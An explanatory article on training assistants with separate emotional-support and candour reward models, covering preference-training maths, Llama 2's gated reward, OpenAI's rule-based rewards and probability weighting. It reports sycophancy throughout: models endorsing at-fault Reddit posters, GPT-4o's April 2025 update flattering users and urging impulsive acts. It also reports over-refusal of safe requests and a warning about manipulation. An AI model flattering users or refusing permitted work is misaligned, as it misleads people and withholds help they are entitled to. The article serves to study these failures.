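# Switching Between Emotional-Support and Honest-Assessment Reward Models by Context

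## What reward models do, and two things a person in distress may want

Developers train AI assistants partly with reward models, which score replies so that training can push the assistant towards higher-scoring ones. An assistant that people consult about their private lives could have two. A support reward would score how well a reply comforts the user and acknowledges their feelings, and a candour reward would score how honestly it assesses the user's conduct, beliefs or work. Switching means choosing which score counts based on the conversation. The idea borrows from how Meta combined separate helpfulness and safety reward models for its language model Llama 2.

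Suppose someone writes, "I shouted at my sister at her wedding and now nobody will talk to me." One friend might say that the family's silence must hurt and ask how the writer is coping. Another might say that the shouting did real damage and that repairing it starts with an apology to her. Both answers are reasonable because the writer didn't say what they wanted. They may be venting, which means telling someone about distress mainly to be heard, without asking for a judgement or a solution. Or they may be evaluation-seeking, which means asking, openly or implicitly, for an honest judgement.

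### How preference training works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions by having it imitate good example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, annotators read two replies to the same message and mark the better one, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, the assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. At this stage engineers call the assistant the policy, meaning a rule that turns a conversation into a reply.

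Lambert's example is a user who panics about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one calls the stress normal and suggests a single practice run and then some rest. An annotator who picks the warmer reply conveys something about the preferred tone without having to define it, which is much of the method's appeal.

The reward model is usually a language model too. It reads a message x and a reply y and produces one number, r(x, y). To connect such numbers with annotators' choices, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that an annotator prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Training then minimises a pairwise loss. For a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂, the loss in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) is

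loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. If the model scores the preferred reply one point above the rejected one, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it has the two the wrong way round by a point, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the model to bring that down. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

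For the last step, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as maximising the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. In the ideal case the solution has a simple form:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β·r(x, y))

The number β stands for how hard the training optimises. If the starting policy produces two replies equally often and one scores a point higher in reward, the higher-scoring reply becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and 20 times as likely at β = 3. A mild preference among annotators can therefore become a near-constant habit in the assistant. Shapira and colleagues also prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(β·r) among the starting policy's replies, whether or not anybody meant to reward it.

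### Acknowledgement and endorsement

A person in distress may want comfort in the form of acknowledgement, endorsement, or both. Acknowledgement means recognising that a feeling is understandable without agreeing with the user's account or conduct, as in "It hurts when a family goes silent." Endorsement means agreeing with the user's account of events or telling them they did nothing wrong, as in "Your sister had it coming." Endorsement is sometimes deserved, because some people who write in distress have been wronged. A candid reply to the wedding message can include any amount of acknowledgement but endorse only what the facts support.

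Measurements also show that comforting a user is distinct from agreeing with them. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 Reddit posts, some venting and some asking for advice. It answered each post three times: with no special instruction, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies on nine behaviours, which fell statistically into three groups that the researchers named Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Soothe and Endorse had a correlation of 0.04, so how much a reply comforts the user says almost nothing about whether it agrees with them. The friend instruction raised soothing by 0.35 standard deviations and endorsement by 0.21. The therapist instruction raised soothing by 0.48 but lowered endorsement by 0.10, so an assistant can evidently comfort users more while agreeing with them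 less.

Some evidence suggests the same separation exists inside the models. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal activations when it agreed with a false claim, agreed with a true one, or praised the user. Each behaviour had its own direction in the activations, and strengthening or weakening one left the others almost unchanged. These results are suggestive at best for family quarrels, because most of the work used arithmetic and simple facts, and praise is not the same as comfort.

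In practice, though, pushing a model towards candour alone tends to make it less warm. The benchmark in *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) puts a model through ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who keeps pressing. It separately scores how often the model gives way without good reason and how often it fails to acknowledge what the user has shared. Under an ordinary prompt, eight recent models gave way in 26% to 64% of the scenarios designed to test for it, and seven of the eight almost never failed to acknowledge the user. The researchers then instructed the models to put accuracy first. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash went from giving way in 64.4% of scenarios to 7.4%, but its failures of acknowledgement rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. The other seven models also gave way less and failed to acknowledge the user more, some only slightly.

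### Social sycophancy and the Reddit verdicts

Sycophancy is the usual name for an assistant's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Early tests fed a model a user's mistaken factual claim and checked whether the model went along with it. That approach is no help with the wedding message, which has no correct answer to check against. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, therefore turned to the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people try to maintain in company. They define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, for example by endorsing conduct that deserves criticism. Their benchmark, ELEPHANT, measures it in four forms:

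- validating the user's emotions and perspective
- hedging where clear guidance would help
- accepting the user's framing of the situation without question
- taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is

Much of the material comes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters answer "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole", and the community reaches a verdict. ELEPHANT includes 2,000 posts by people the community judged to be in the wrong, here called at-fault posters. Later experiments use these verdicts as the closest available substitute for correct answers about people's conduct. In one case, a user who was two years into a relationship had been pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. OpenAI's GPT-4o told the user that this was not wrong and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand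 the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models between March and September 2025. On general advice questions, the models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for human respondents. When posters were at fault, the models' rates of validating, hedging and accepting the user's framing averaged 46 percentage points higher than those of human commenters.

The most informative test used 1,591 posts whose writers the community had cleared of blame. The researchers had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side and asked every model for a verdict on both versions. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of the pairs, ranging from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for the small Llama-3-8B. If the person who shouted and the sister each asked a model at the top of that range, both would probably come away believing they were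 in the right.

Newer models have since replaced most of these, and the benchmark has a weakness that matters for support. Pulipaka and colleagues object that ELEPHANT counts acknowledgement as sycophancy, so a reply can lose marks for a kind opening sentence even when a frank judgement follows. This objection has force against the validation figures but little against the two-sided test, where the model must give a verdict and warmth cannot affect the count. An earlier version of the paper, *ELEPHANT* (2025), calls the Reddit verdicts an imperfect proxy because they come from strangers and reflect the outlook of Reddit's users, and because critics have found the forum both too lenient and too harsh.

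### Why one score can merge comfort with agreement

Acknowledgement and endorsement are distinct, but the pairwise loss does not guarantee that a reward model will learn the difference. Suppose annotators' true preferences follow a score a·C + b·E, where C is how comforting a reply is and E is how far it endorses the user. A comparison gives information only about the difference between two replies' scores, a·ΔC + b·ΔE. If the more comforting reply in every pair is also the more endorsing one, and by the same amount, the data determine the sum a + b but not a and b separately. Annotators who care only about comfort would then produce the same data as annotators who care only about agreement. This is a special case of the general result that comparisons can identify only those features of a reward that change the differences between replies. The result appears in a statistical treatment that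 shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

Collecting more varied pairs would help only if annotators notice endorsement, and often they don't. Chi and colleagues asked 94 American adults without clinical training to mark the same nine behaviours in replies. By majority vote, they identified 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both confirmed. They also rated the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, despite the difference in how much each endorsed. The sample is small, and the trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement, so the exact rate is unreliable. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in 877 people's ratings of chatbots in conversation, where perceived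 sycophancy was associated with perceived empathy.

Researchers dispute how much endorsement gets into preference data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that annotators are more likely to prefer a reply that matches the user's views. For personal advice, the effect looks small. Cheng and colleagues examined pairs of replies to 1,445 advice queries and found validation in 38% of the preferred replies and 33% of the rejected ones, with no significant difference in how often the two accepted the user's framing. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) similarly found, across three datasets, that preferred replies are somewhat more validating on average, that ties are common, and that the largest margins often occur where agreement is appropriate.

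Optimisation can still amplify a small bias in a reward model. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the top-scoring one, agreement increased on those prompts and decreased on the rest.

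*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest counter-evidence. It measured sycophancy at each training stage of three small open models. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These pipelines trained the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning against a learned score. Even so, if an assistant is already inclined to endorse before preference training begins, a reward that is neutral about endorsement will leave that inclination in place, so a better reward has to penalize it.

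### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described what happened when the part of its reward that did this lost influence. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April.

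OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

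That can happen even if the primary signal itself doesn't change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid reply one point above an agreeable one, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeable reply two points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.6 and the thumbs signal 0.4, the candid reply's lead becomes 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and training starts to favour agreement.

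The usual checks did not stop the launch. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and relied on the positive signals from users. Several things changed at once, so the episode does not show that the thumbs signal alone was the cause. It does show that a reward that discourages sycophancy is not enough, because the outcome also depends on how the developer combines it with other rewards.

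### Three ways to combine the two rewards

Switching uses a gate (a rule or classifier) to decide whether the support reward or the candour reward counts in a given conversation. Weighting adds the two scores in proportions that depend on how likely the user is to be venting or seeking an evaluation. Rewarding both trains the model to acknowledge the user's feelings and be honest about their conduct in every reply, whatever the user seems to want.

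## The case for switching between two reward models

Switching has a precedent in Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of the Llama 2 language models, which Meta released in July 2023. Meta wanted the assistant to be helpful and safe, but those goals conflict when a user asks for something dangerous, such as detailed instructions for making a bomb. Meta therefore trained two reward models and wrote a rule for choosing between their scores.

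### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta separated helpfulness from safety from the start of data collection. Annotators wrote the messages and marked how strongly they preferred one reply to the other. They judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for safety, under different guidelines. For safety, for instance, Meta told them to concentrate on adversarial messages, which are written to provoke bad behaviour. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons this way and added about 1.5 million from public datasets.

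Each reward model also learned from some of the other's data. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons plus a sample of safety and public comparisons. The safety model trained mostly on safety comparisons, with 10% helpfulness data. Meta found that this 10% was especially useful when both replies were safe and the model had to rank them on other grounds.

The table shows how often, as a percentage, each model correctly predicted annotators' choices on comparisons held back from training. Guessing would score 50%. "Clear pairs" are those in which the annotator called one reply significantly better.

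| Reward model | Safety test, all pairs | Safety test, clear pairs | Helpfulness test, all pairs | Helpfulness test, clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5 | 94.3 | 56.2 | 64.6 |
| Helpfulness | 62.8 | 89.9 | 63.2 | 80.7 |

Each model did better on its own test. Meta explained that a single model would have to tell adversarial messages from ordinary ones as well as rank the replies, and that splitting the work made it easier. The figures only partly support this. The safety model was poor at judging helpfulness, trailing the helpfulness model by 7 points overall and by 16 on the clear pairs. But the figures don't include a single model trained equally on everything, and the helpfulness model, which had seen some safety data, came within 2 points of the safety model on the safety test.

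### The gate in Llama 2

During reinforcement learning, Meta scored replies from 0 to 1 and used one of the two scores as the reward:

reward = safety score, if the message carries a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

This rule combines a prompt-side gate and a response-side gate. The prompt-side gate is the tag, which depends only on what the user wrote. Meta had tagged the messages in its training set that might elicit unsafe replies, and helpfulness did not count at all for those messages. The response-side gate is the threshold of 0.15, which applies to the score of the assistant's reply. It catches unsafe replies to messages that look harmless.

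On Meta's safety test set, the threshold caught 55% of unsafe replies (a recall of 0.55), and 89% of the replies it flagged were unsafe (a precision of 0.89). For every 100 unsafe replies, it would miss 45 and wrongly flag about seven safe ones. An unsafe reply that the threshold missed still received its full helpfulness score if the message was untagged, so the rule depended heavily on the tags.

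Meta first applied the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), to the chosen score. This undoes the squashing of scores into the range from 0 to 1, which crowds good replies together near the top. After the logit, the step from 0.50 to 0.58 becomes 0.32, while the same-sized step from 0.90 to 0.98 becomes 1.69, so training can still distinguish a good reply from a very good one. Meta then whitened the rewards by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, so that they centre on zero with a typical spread of one. Meta reported that this made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the penalty for drifting away from the starting policy.

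### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

A year later, OpenAI published a method that also depends on the type of request and comes closer to emotional support. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) sort requests by the reply they call for. The assistant should answer some requests in full and refuse others briefly. When someone expresses a wish to die or asks for methods of self-harm, it should give a "soft refusal", which responds to the person's distress without providing the methods.

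A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that simple statements about each reply are true, such as that it contains an apology or insults the user. The class of the request determines how much each statement matters. A soft refusal must encourage the user to seek professional help, but the same encouragement counts against a brief refusal. The self-harm rules amount to a small support reward that applies only in that context, since they also require an apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state and treat judgemental language as unacceptable.

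OpenAI did not let this reward replace the ordinary one. The total is a sum:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a number derived from the grader's probabilities, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated four replies to each training message, ranging from ideal to unacceptable, and adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked the replies correctly. The helpfulness score always counts toward the total here, and the rules correct it, whereas in Llama 2 the helpfulness score is dropped for tagged messages.

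Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about as large as GPT-4. They scored each by F1, which here combines the share of replies free of disallowed content with the share of safe requests the model did not refuse. In blind ratings by members of the research team, the version trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, and one trained for helpfulness alone scored 95.8. A version trained on human safety comparisons never produced disallowed content, but it scored 91.7 because it refused about 15% of safe requests.

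These results provide little evidence about comfort. The human evaluation covered 283 requests that deserved an answer and 70 that deserved a brief refusal, but none from the self-harm class. When the researchers examined the style of soft refusals separately, they found it poor under their default settings. It improved after they raised the number of training requests calling for soft refusals from about a quarter of the number of safe requests to roughly the same number. A reward written for one context evidently needs enough training conversations from that context to be effective.

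The researchers also tried something closer to a true switch, dropping the helpfulness score on safety-related requests and using the rules alone. For a medium-sized model, F1 fell from 94.1 to 92.7, and the model refused slightly more safe requests. With standard errors of 0.8 and 0.9, that difference could be noise, but it doesn't support the idea that replacing a reward works better than adding to it.

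### What Meta and OpenAI did afterwards

Meta moved away from paired reward models within a year. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one reward model "covering different capabilities". Meta used it to choose the best of 10 to 30 candidate replies to each message, and used the chosen replies for supervised fine-tuning. The last stage was direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference comparisons without computing a reward, so Llama 2's gate could not be used there. Meta had also tried reinforcement learning like Llama 2's, and found that direct preference optimization needed less computing power for large models and produced models that followed instructions better. Because Meta changed the whole procedure, its decision to drop the gate is not evidence that the gate had worked badly.

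Two months later, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta (2024) proposed a more thorough form of switching in *The Perfect Blend*. They divide training messages into non-overlapping classes, such as general chat and harmful intent, and assign each class a reward model. Developers can set the classes while collecting data or have a language model sort the messages. The method has no response-side threshold on the reward, but separate judges check replies for particular faults, such as factual errors or needless refusals.

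Whether Meta's current products use anything similar is unknown. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Muse Spark, a 2026 successor to the Llama models, as undisclosed. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes a sycophancy test, but testing a finished model cannot show how its developer combined the rewards. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update describes several reward signals with different weights, which resembles the sum in Rule-Based Rewards more than the switch in Llama 2.

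### Which reward takes the place of safety

Anyone who applies Llama 2's gate to support and candour must first decide which one gets the priority that safety had. Meta tagged messages that might lead to an unsafe reply, so doubtful messages went to the safety model. A very low safety score also overrode helpfulness when the message had no tag.

A developer who prioritises candour tags every message that might be asking for a judgement, while one who prioritises support tags every message that might come from someone in distress. A message about shouting at a sister's wedding fits both descriptions. The most honest reply earns the highest reward under the first approach, and the most comforting reply earns it under the second. The two developers could use the same pair of reward models and equally accurate classifiers and still produce assistants that treat every ambiguous message in opposite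 ways.

The response-side gate also reverses depending on which score takes safety's role. If candour does, the threshold sets a minimum candour score, and a flattering reply loses its support score even when the user is venting. If support does, the threshold penalises cruel replies to people who asked for an honest opinion.

An invented example shows what the floor does. Suppose the assistant writes three replies to the wedding message. Reply A comforts the writer and agrees that the family is being unfair. Reply B comforts the writer and says that the shouting did harm. Reply C says bluntly that the shouting did harm and offers no comfort. The last three columns give the reward each reply receives.

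| Reply | Support score | Candour score | Venting, pure switch | Venting, candour floor of 0.15 | Evaluation-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.9** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | **0.7** | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.9** |

If a prompt-side gate alone chooses the reward model, A gets the highest reward when the gate classes the message as venting, and C does when the gate classes it as a request for evaluation. B never gets the highest reward, although it is nearly the best on candour and a good second on support. With the candour floor of 0.15, B gets the highest reward for venting, because A's candour score of 0.1 is below the floor and becomes its reward.

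However, the floor does not penalise a reply that scores just above it. If A had scored 0.16 for candour, it would have kept its 0.9 and won. A support floor of 0.15 would not change the evaluation column either, because C scores 0.2 for support. B would win there only if the developer raised that floor above 0.2. A gentler remedy is to train the candour model on some support comparisons too. Llama 2's safety model learned from a little helpfulness data and became better at ranking replies that were all safe. A candour model trained this way might likewise prefer the kinder of two honest replies, which could be enough for B to win, since C's lead is only 0.1.

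### Scores from two different scales

The candour floor also creates a technical problem. Under a pure switch, one model scores all the replies to a message. With the floor, A's reward comes from the candour model while B's and C's come from the support model, and training compares them as if they were on the same scale.

Preference training doesn't guarantee that the two reward models' scores are comparable, because the pairwise loss ignores any constant added to all of a model's scores. This constant doesn't affect which replies become more likely when one model scores every reply to a message, but it does when the two models score different replies to the same message.

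On the logit scale, A's 0.1 becomes −2.20, B's 0.7 becomes 0.85 and C's 0.2 becomes −1.39, so B leads. Suppose training had left all the support model's raw scores four points lower. The model would still rank every pair of replies the same way and fit the annotators' choices equally well. But B would score −3.15 and C −5.39, while A, the flattering reply, would stay at −2.20 because its reward comes from the candour model. A would therefore win even though it fell below the floor.

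Meta's whitening does not solve this, because Meta applied it after the gate had chosen between the rewards. At that point it shifts and rescales them all together, leaving their order unchanged. A developer would need to put the two models' scores on a common scale before the gate, for example by having people rate the same replies for both qualities and calibrating each model against the ratings. Meta compared its reward models' scores with ratings from three annotators on a seven-point scale and found them well calibrated overall. That makes a large mismatch in Llama 2 less likely, but a new pair of models would need its own check.

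### What the deployed assistant has to learn

The gate and the reward models are used only during training, and afterwards the policy responds to users without them. *FACES* (2026), which trains an emotional-support model with a gated reward, states that it uses reward models only during training. An assistant trained by switching must therefore have learned to recognise for itself whether a user is venting or asking for an evaluation.

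An experiment with simulated users shows how this can fail. *RLVER* (2025) trains a policy on 500 scenarios. In each one, a language model plays a person with a problem for up to ten turns, and the reward depends on how that simulated person feels. Nearly a quarter of these users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2026) varied that share from zero to 50% and then tested each trained model on 1,000 Reddit posts, half of them written by people who were at fault.

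In the main condition, the policy had no access to what each user wanted, and the users' opening messages gave poor clues. It became more likely to endorse everyone (a threshold shift) rather than only the users who wanted endorsement (targeting). Its endorsement rate for at-fault posters stayed at about the original model's 34% when no users sought validation, and rose by three to four percentage points for every ten percentage points added to the share of users who did.

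The result changed when the researchers stated each user's goal during training, either in the assistant's instructions or in the user's first message. The policy then mostly learned to reserve validation for users who wanted it. It endorsed at least 96% of posters when the stated goal was validation, whether or not they were at fault, but when the user had another goal, it endorsed at-fault posters less often than the original model did.

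Zhang and colleagues used neither a candour reward nor a gate, and their policy was a small model with 7 billion parameters, but their experiment is still relevant to switching. Stating the goal produced something very close to the pure switch in the example, and nearly everyone who wanted validation got reply A. A developer who ran a classifier on live conversations and passed its output to the assistant should expect the same result unless something like a candour floor prevented it.

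Hiding the goal shows why the gate should rely only on text that the policy will also see. Suppose a developer labels training messages using something absent from the conversation, such as a questionnaire that users filled in. Among messages that look identical to the policy, a fraction p receive the support reward and the rest receive the candour reward. The average reward for a reply is then

p × support score + (1 − p) × candour score

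A switch that depends on hidden information thus becomes a weighted combination with a weight nobody chose. Llama 2's tags largely avoided this problem because a dangerous request is usually visible in the message itself, while a wish for comfort often isn't.

### Clearer instructions, and no averaging of conflicting preferences

The strongest argument for switching begins with the annotators, who must each decide how much comfort matters relative to honesty when asked which of two replies to the wedding message is "better", and may decide differently. Meta said it separated its safety and helpfulness data partly so that it could write specific guidelines for each. Mu and colleagues report that when guidance was too loose, some annotators preferred replies that answered self-harm messages with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

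Separate questions would also address the frequent overlap of comfort and agreement in preference data. If annotators judge some pairs only on which reply is more honest about the user's conduct, endorsement of that conduct affects the candour score directly rather than being inferred from a general preference. Annotators would still have to notice the endorsement, which the untrained readers in the study by Chi and colleagues often failed to do. But those readers were marking several behaviours at once, and a single question might focus annotators' attention better.

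Separation can also limit the damage from bad data. In OpenAI's first attempt to train on human safety comparisons, too few of the examples for safe requests showed a refusal as the worse reply. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, yet the resulting assistant refused every safe request in the evaluation. With separate models, a fault in the candour data would be easier to trace, and a gate that used only the prompt would keep that fault from affecting conversations it classed as venting.

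The other half of the argument is about training the policy. Xu and colleagues object to using one fixed combination of rewards for every message. A mixture of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit harmless conversations, they write, but lead to risky replies in dangerous ones. With separate classes, the policy can be trained towards a different goal on each kind of message, without a contrary reward diluting the effect. They concede that a sufficiently large model could in principle do well on both kinds, but they claim that a fixed mixture makes progress on each goal smaller than it needs to be.

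The experiment used five classes of message and three reward models, with Llama 3 70B as the base model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the best variant of the new method scored 36.8, compared with 24.3 for standard reinforcement learning against a single reward model. The gains were much less clear on safety and refusals, the pair of goals most like support and candour. The standard method gave unsafe replies in 3% of tests and needlessly refused 12% of harmless requests. One variant of the new method reduced unsafe replies to 2% and had the same refusal rate. Another reduced needless refusals to 4% but raised unsafe replies to 5%, and the third reduced unsafe replies to 1% but raised needless refusals to 24%.

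The comparison also changed several things at once. The new method had its own optimisers and the judges that check for faults, while the baseline used a single reward model trained on merged data, so the researchers did not test a weighted sum of separate scores. When they removed the judges and kept the separate reward models, performance on some coding tests collapsed after about 180 training steps, much as it had under the standard method. The judges therefore account for at least part of the improvement. Switching also still requires weights, since the method assigns one to each class when it combines their effects on the policy.

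The argument against averaging is most persuasive when the two goals require incompatible replies, as when an assistant must either explain how to build a bomb or refuse. Support and candour can fit in the same reply. In reply B, the assistant acknowledges that the family's silence hurts and also says that the shouting was wrong. The case for switching between support and candour therefore also depends on the assumption that some people who vent are better off without the candour.

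### The nearest published systems

No published system appears to have trained an assistant with a support reward, a candour reward and a gate that switches between them. The closest systems each cover part of this design. *RLVER* rewards making the user feel better but has no reward for honesty. *FACES* gates several components of its reward, but all of them concern emotional support. OpenAI's rules for self-harm conversations vary with the type of request, but they cover how to decline a dangerous request kindly, not how to assess the user's conduct.

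The method closest to a context-dependent gate is CARE, from *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper observes that a distressed person's needs change during a conversation, while most reward models apply the same standard at every turn. CARE trains a model to write a new scoring guide for each turn, then freezes that model and uses its guides to reward the policy. Adding CARE to RLVER and to another training method improved scores on three benchmarks under three different language-model judges, with the largest gains in long conversations. So adapting the reward to the context at each turn can help, at least when every option is a form of support. The paper also warns that an adaptive reward can make an assistant more persuasive as well as more supportive, and it recommends monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

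## The case for weighting the rewards by what the user probably wants

A gate has to class the wedding message as venting or as a request for judgement, even though the message doesn't settle the matter. Weighting avoids that decision. The developer estimates the probability p that the user is venting and sets

reward = p × support score + (1 − p) × candour score

A switch based on hidden information produces this same average by accident, but here the developer estimates the weight deliberately. If the estimate is right, each reply gets the average reward it would get from a switch that always matched what the user wanted.

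### What the formula rewards

For the three replies to the wedding message, the formula gives A (comfort and agreement) a reward of 0.1 + 0.8p, B (comfort and honesty) 0.8 − 0.1p, and C (blunt honesty) 0.9 − 0.7p.

| Reply | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 | **0.82** |
| B | 0.79 | **0.77** | **0.75** | **0.73** | 0.71 |
| C | **0.83** | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

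C has the highest expected reward when p, the probability that the user is venting, is below 0.17. B has the highest between 0.17 and 0.78, and A has the highest above 0.78. At p = 0.6, a gate that considers only the more likely need would select A, which scores 0.9 if the user is venting and 0.1 if they wanted a judgement, for an average of 0.58. B scores 0.7 and 0.8 in those two cases, for an average of 0.74.

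Weighting also removes the sudden jump in reward at the gate's cut-off. With a switch, a tiny change in the classifier's output can move A's reward from 0.1 to 0.9, whereas with weighting, a change of 0.01 in p moves it by 0.008.

The estimate can also change as the conversation continues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.5 after the opening message. The user then writes "Was I wrong?", and people who want a judgement write this four times as often as people who are venting. The odds of venting fall from 1:1 to 1:4, so p becomes 0.2, and B still has the highest reward. A second, independent cue of the same strength lowers p to 0.06, and C then has the highest reward.

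### Two sources of error

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give this view a mathematical basis in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, where they treat a message as an incomplete statement of what the user wants. Two annotators comparing the same replies may agree only about 65% of the time, partly because they imagine different circumstances behind the message.

Ordinary preference training handles such disagreement badly because it tends to count how often a reply wins, not by how much. Suppose 60% of annotators imagine that the wedding writer is venting and pick A over B, while 40% imagine a request for judgement and pick B. A wins the count, but it is only 0.2 better for the first group and 0.7 worse for the second, so B is better on average by 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.16. Pitis and colleagues propose working out the context first, then judging the replies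 within it.

They also show how errors in the two steps add up. Let z stand for a context, here either venting or evaluation-seeking. For a given pair of replies, let Δ_z be the true difference in their value in context z, and let p(z) be the true probability of that context. A hat marks an estimate, so Δ̂_z is the difference according to the reward model. The true overall difference is Δ = Σ p(z)Δ_z and the estimated one is Δ̂ = Σ p̂(z)Δ̂_z. Adding and subtracting Σ p(z)Δ̂_z gives

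Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z)(Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ Δ̂_z(p(z) − p̂(z))

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its parts, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z)|Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z||p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum is the error in judging replies once the context is known. The second is the error in inferring the context, which counts more when the replies differ a lot.

For a gate, which bets everything on one context, the bound becomes simpler. If the user's true context is c and the gate picks ĉ, then

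|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The last term is zero if the gate is right; otherwise, it is the disagreement between the two reward models about this pair. The support model scores A 0.2 above B and the candour model scores B 0.7 above A, so a wrong gate can add an error of 0.9 even if both models are accurate. If one reply is both kinder and more honest than the other, both models prefer it, so a wrong gate adds little error. Before building a gate, a developer can learn how much it matters by scoring a sample of replies with both models and seeing how often they disagree.

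Weighting limits the error on ambiguous messages better than a gate does, but it can add error on clear ones. An estimate of p that is off by 0.2 adds at most 0.18 to the error on A and B, far less than a wrong gate adds. If a user plainly wants a judgement and p is estimated at 0.3, weighting adds 0.27, while a correct gate adds nothing.

### Whether reward models take notice of context

The separation only helps if a reward model ranks replies differently when the context changes. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in pairs. Each pair has one request, two replies, and two contexts that reverse which reply is better. In one pair, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The reply about vitamins and history is better for a nutrition class, while the reply about sales is better for a business competition. Neither reply is better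 without the context, so a model that doesn't use it can do no better than chance.

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on part of the data and tested it on new requests. It chose correctly 51.1% of the time without the context, 98.5% with a one-sentence criterion, and 96.2% with a description of the user's situation. GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.1% with the criterion and 74.8% with the description. People who checked 100 examples of each kind agreed with the labels at least 95% of the time.

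In other, less encouraging tests, the researchers told models to rate bad answers higher, which should have reversed their usual preferences. On a set of real chatbot comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo still matched the original preference in 39% of cases, and the specially trained model did so in 52%. A reward model can apparently be given the context "this user is venting" and still score responses as it did before.

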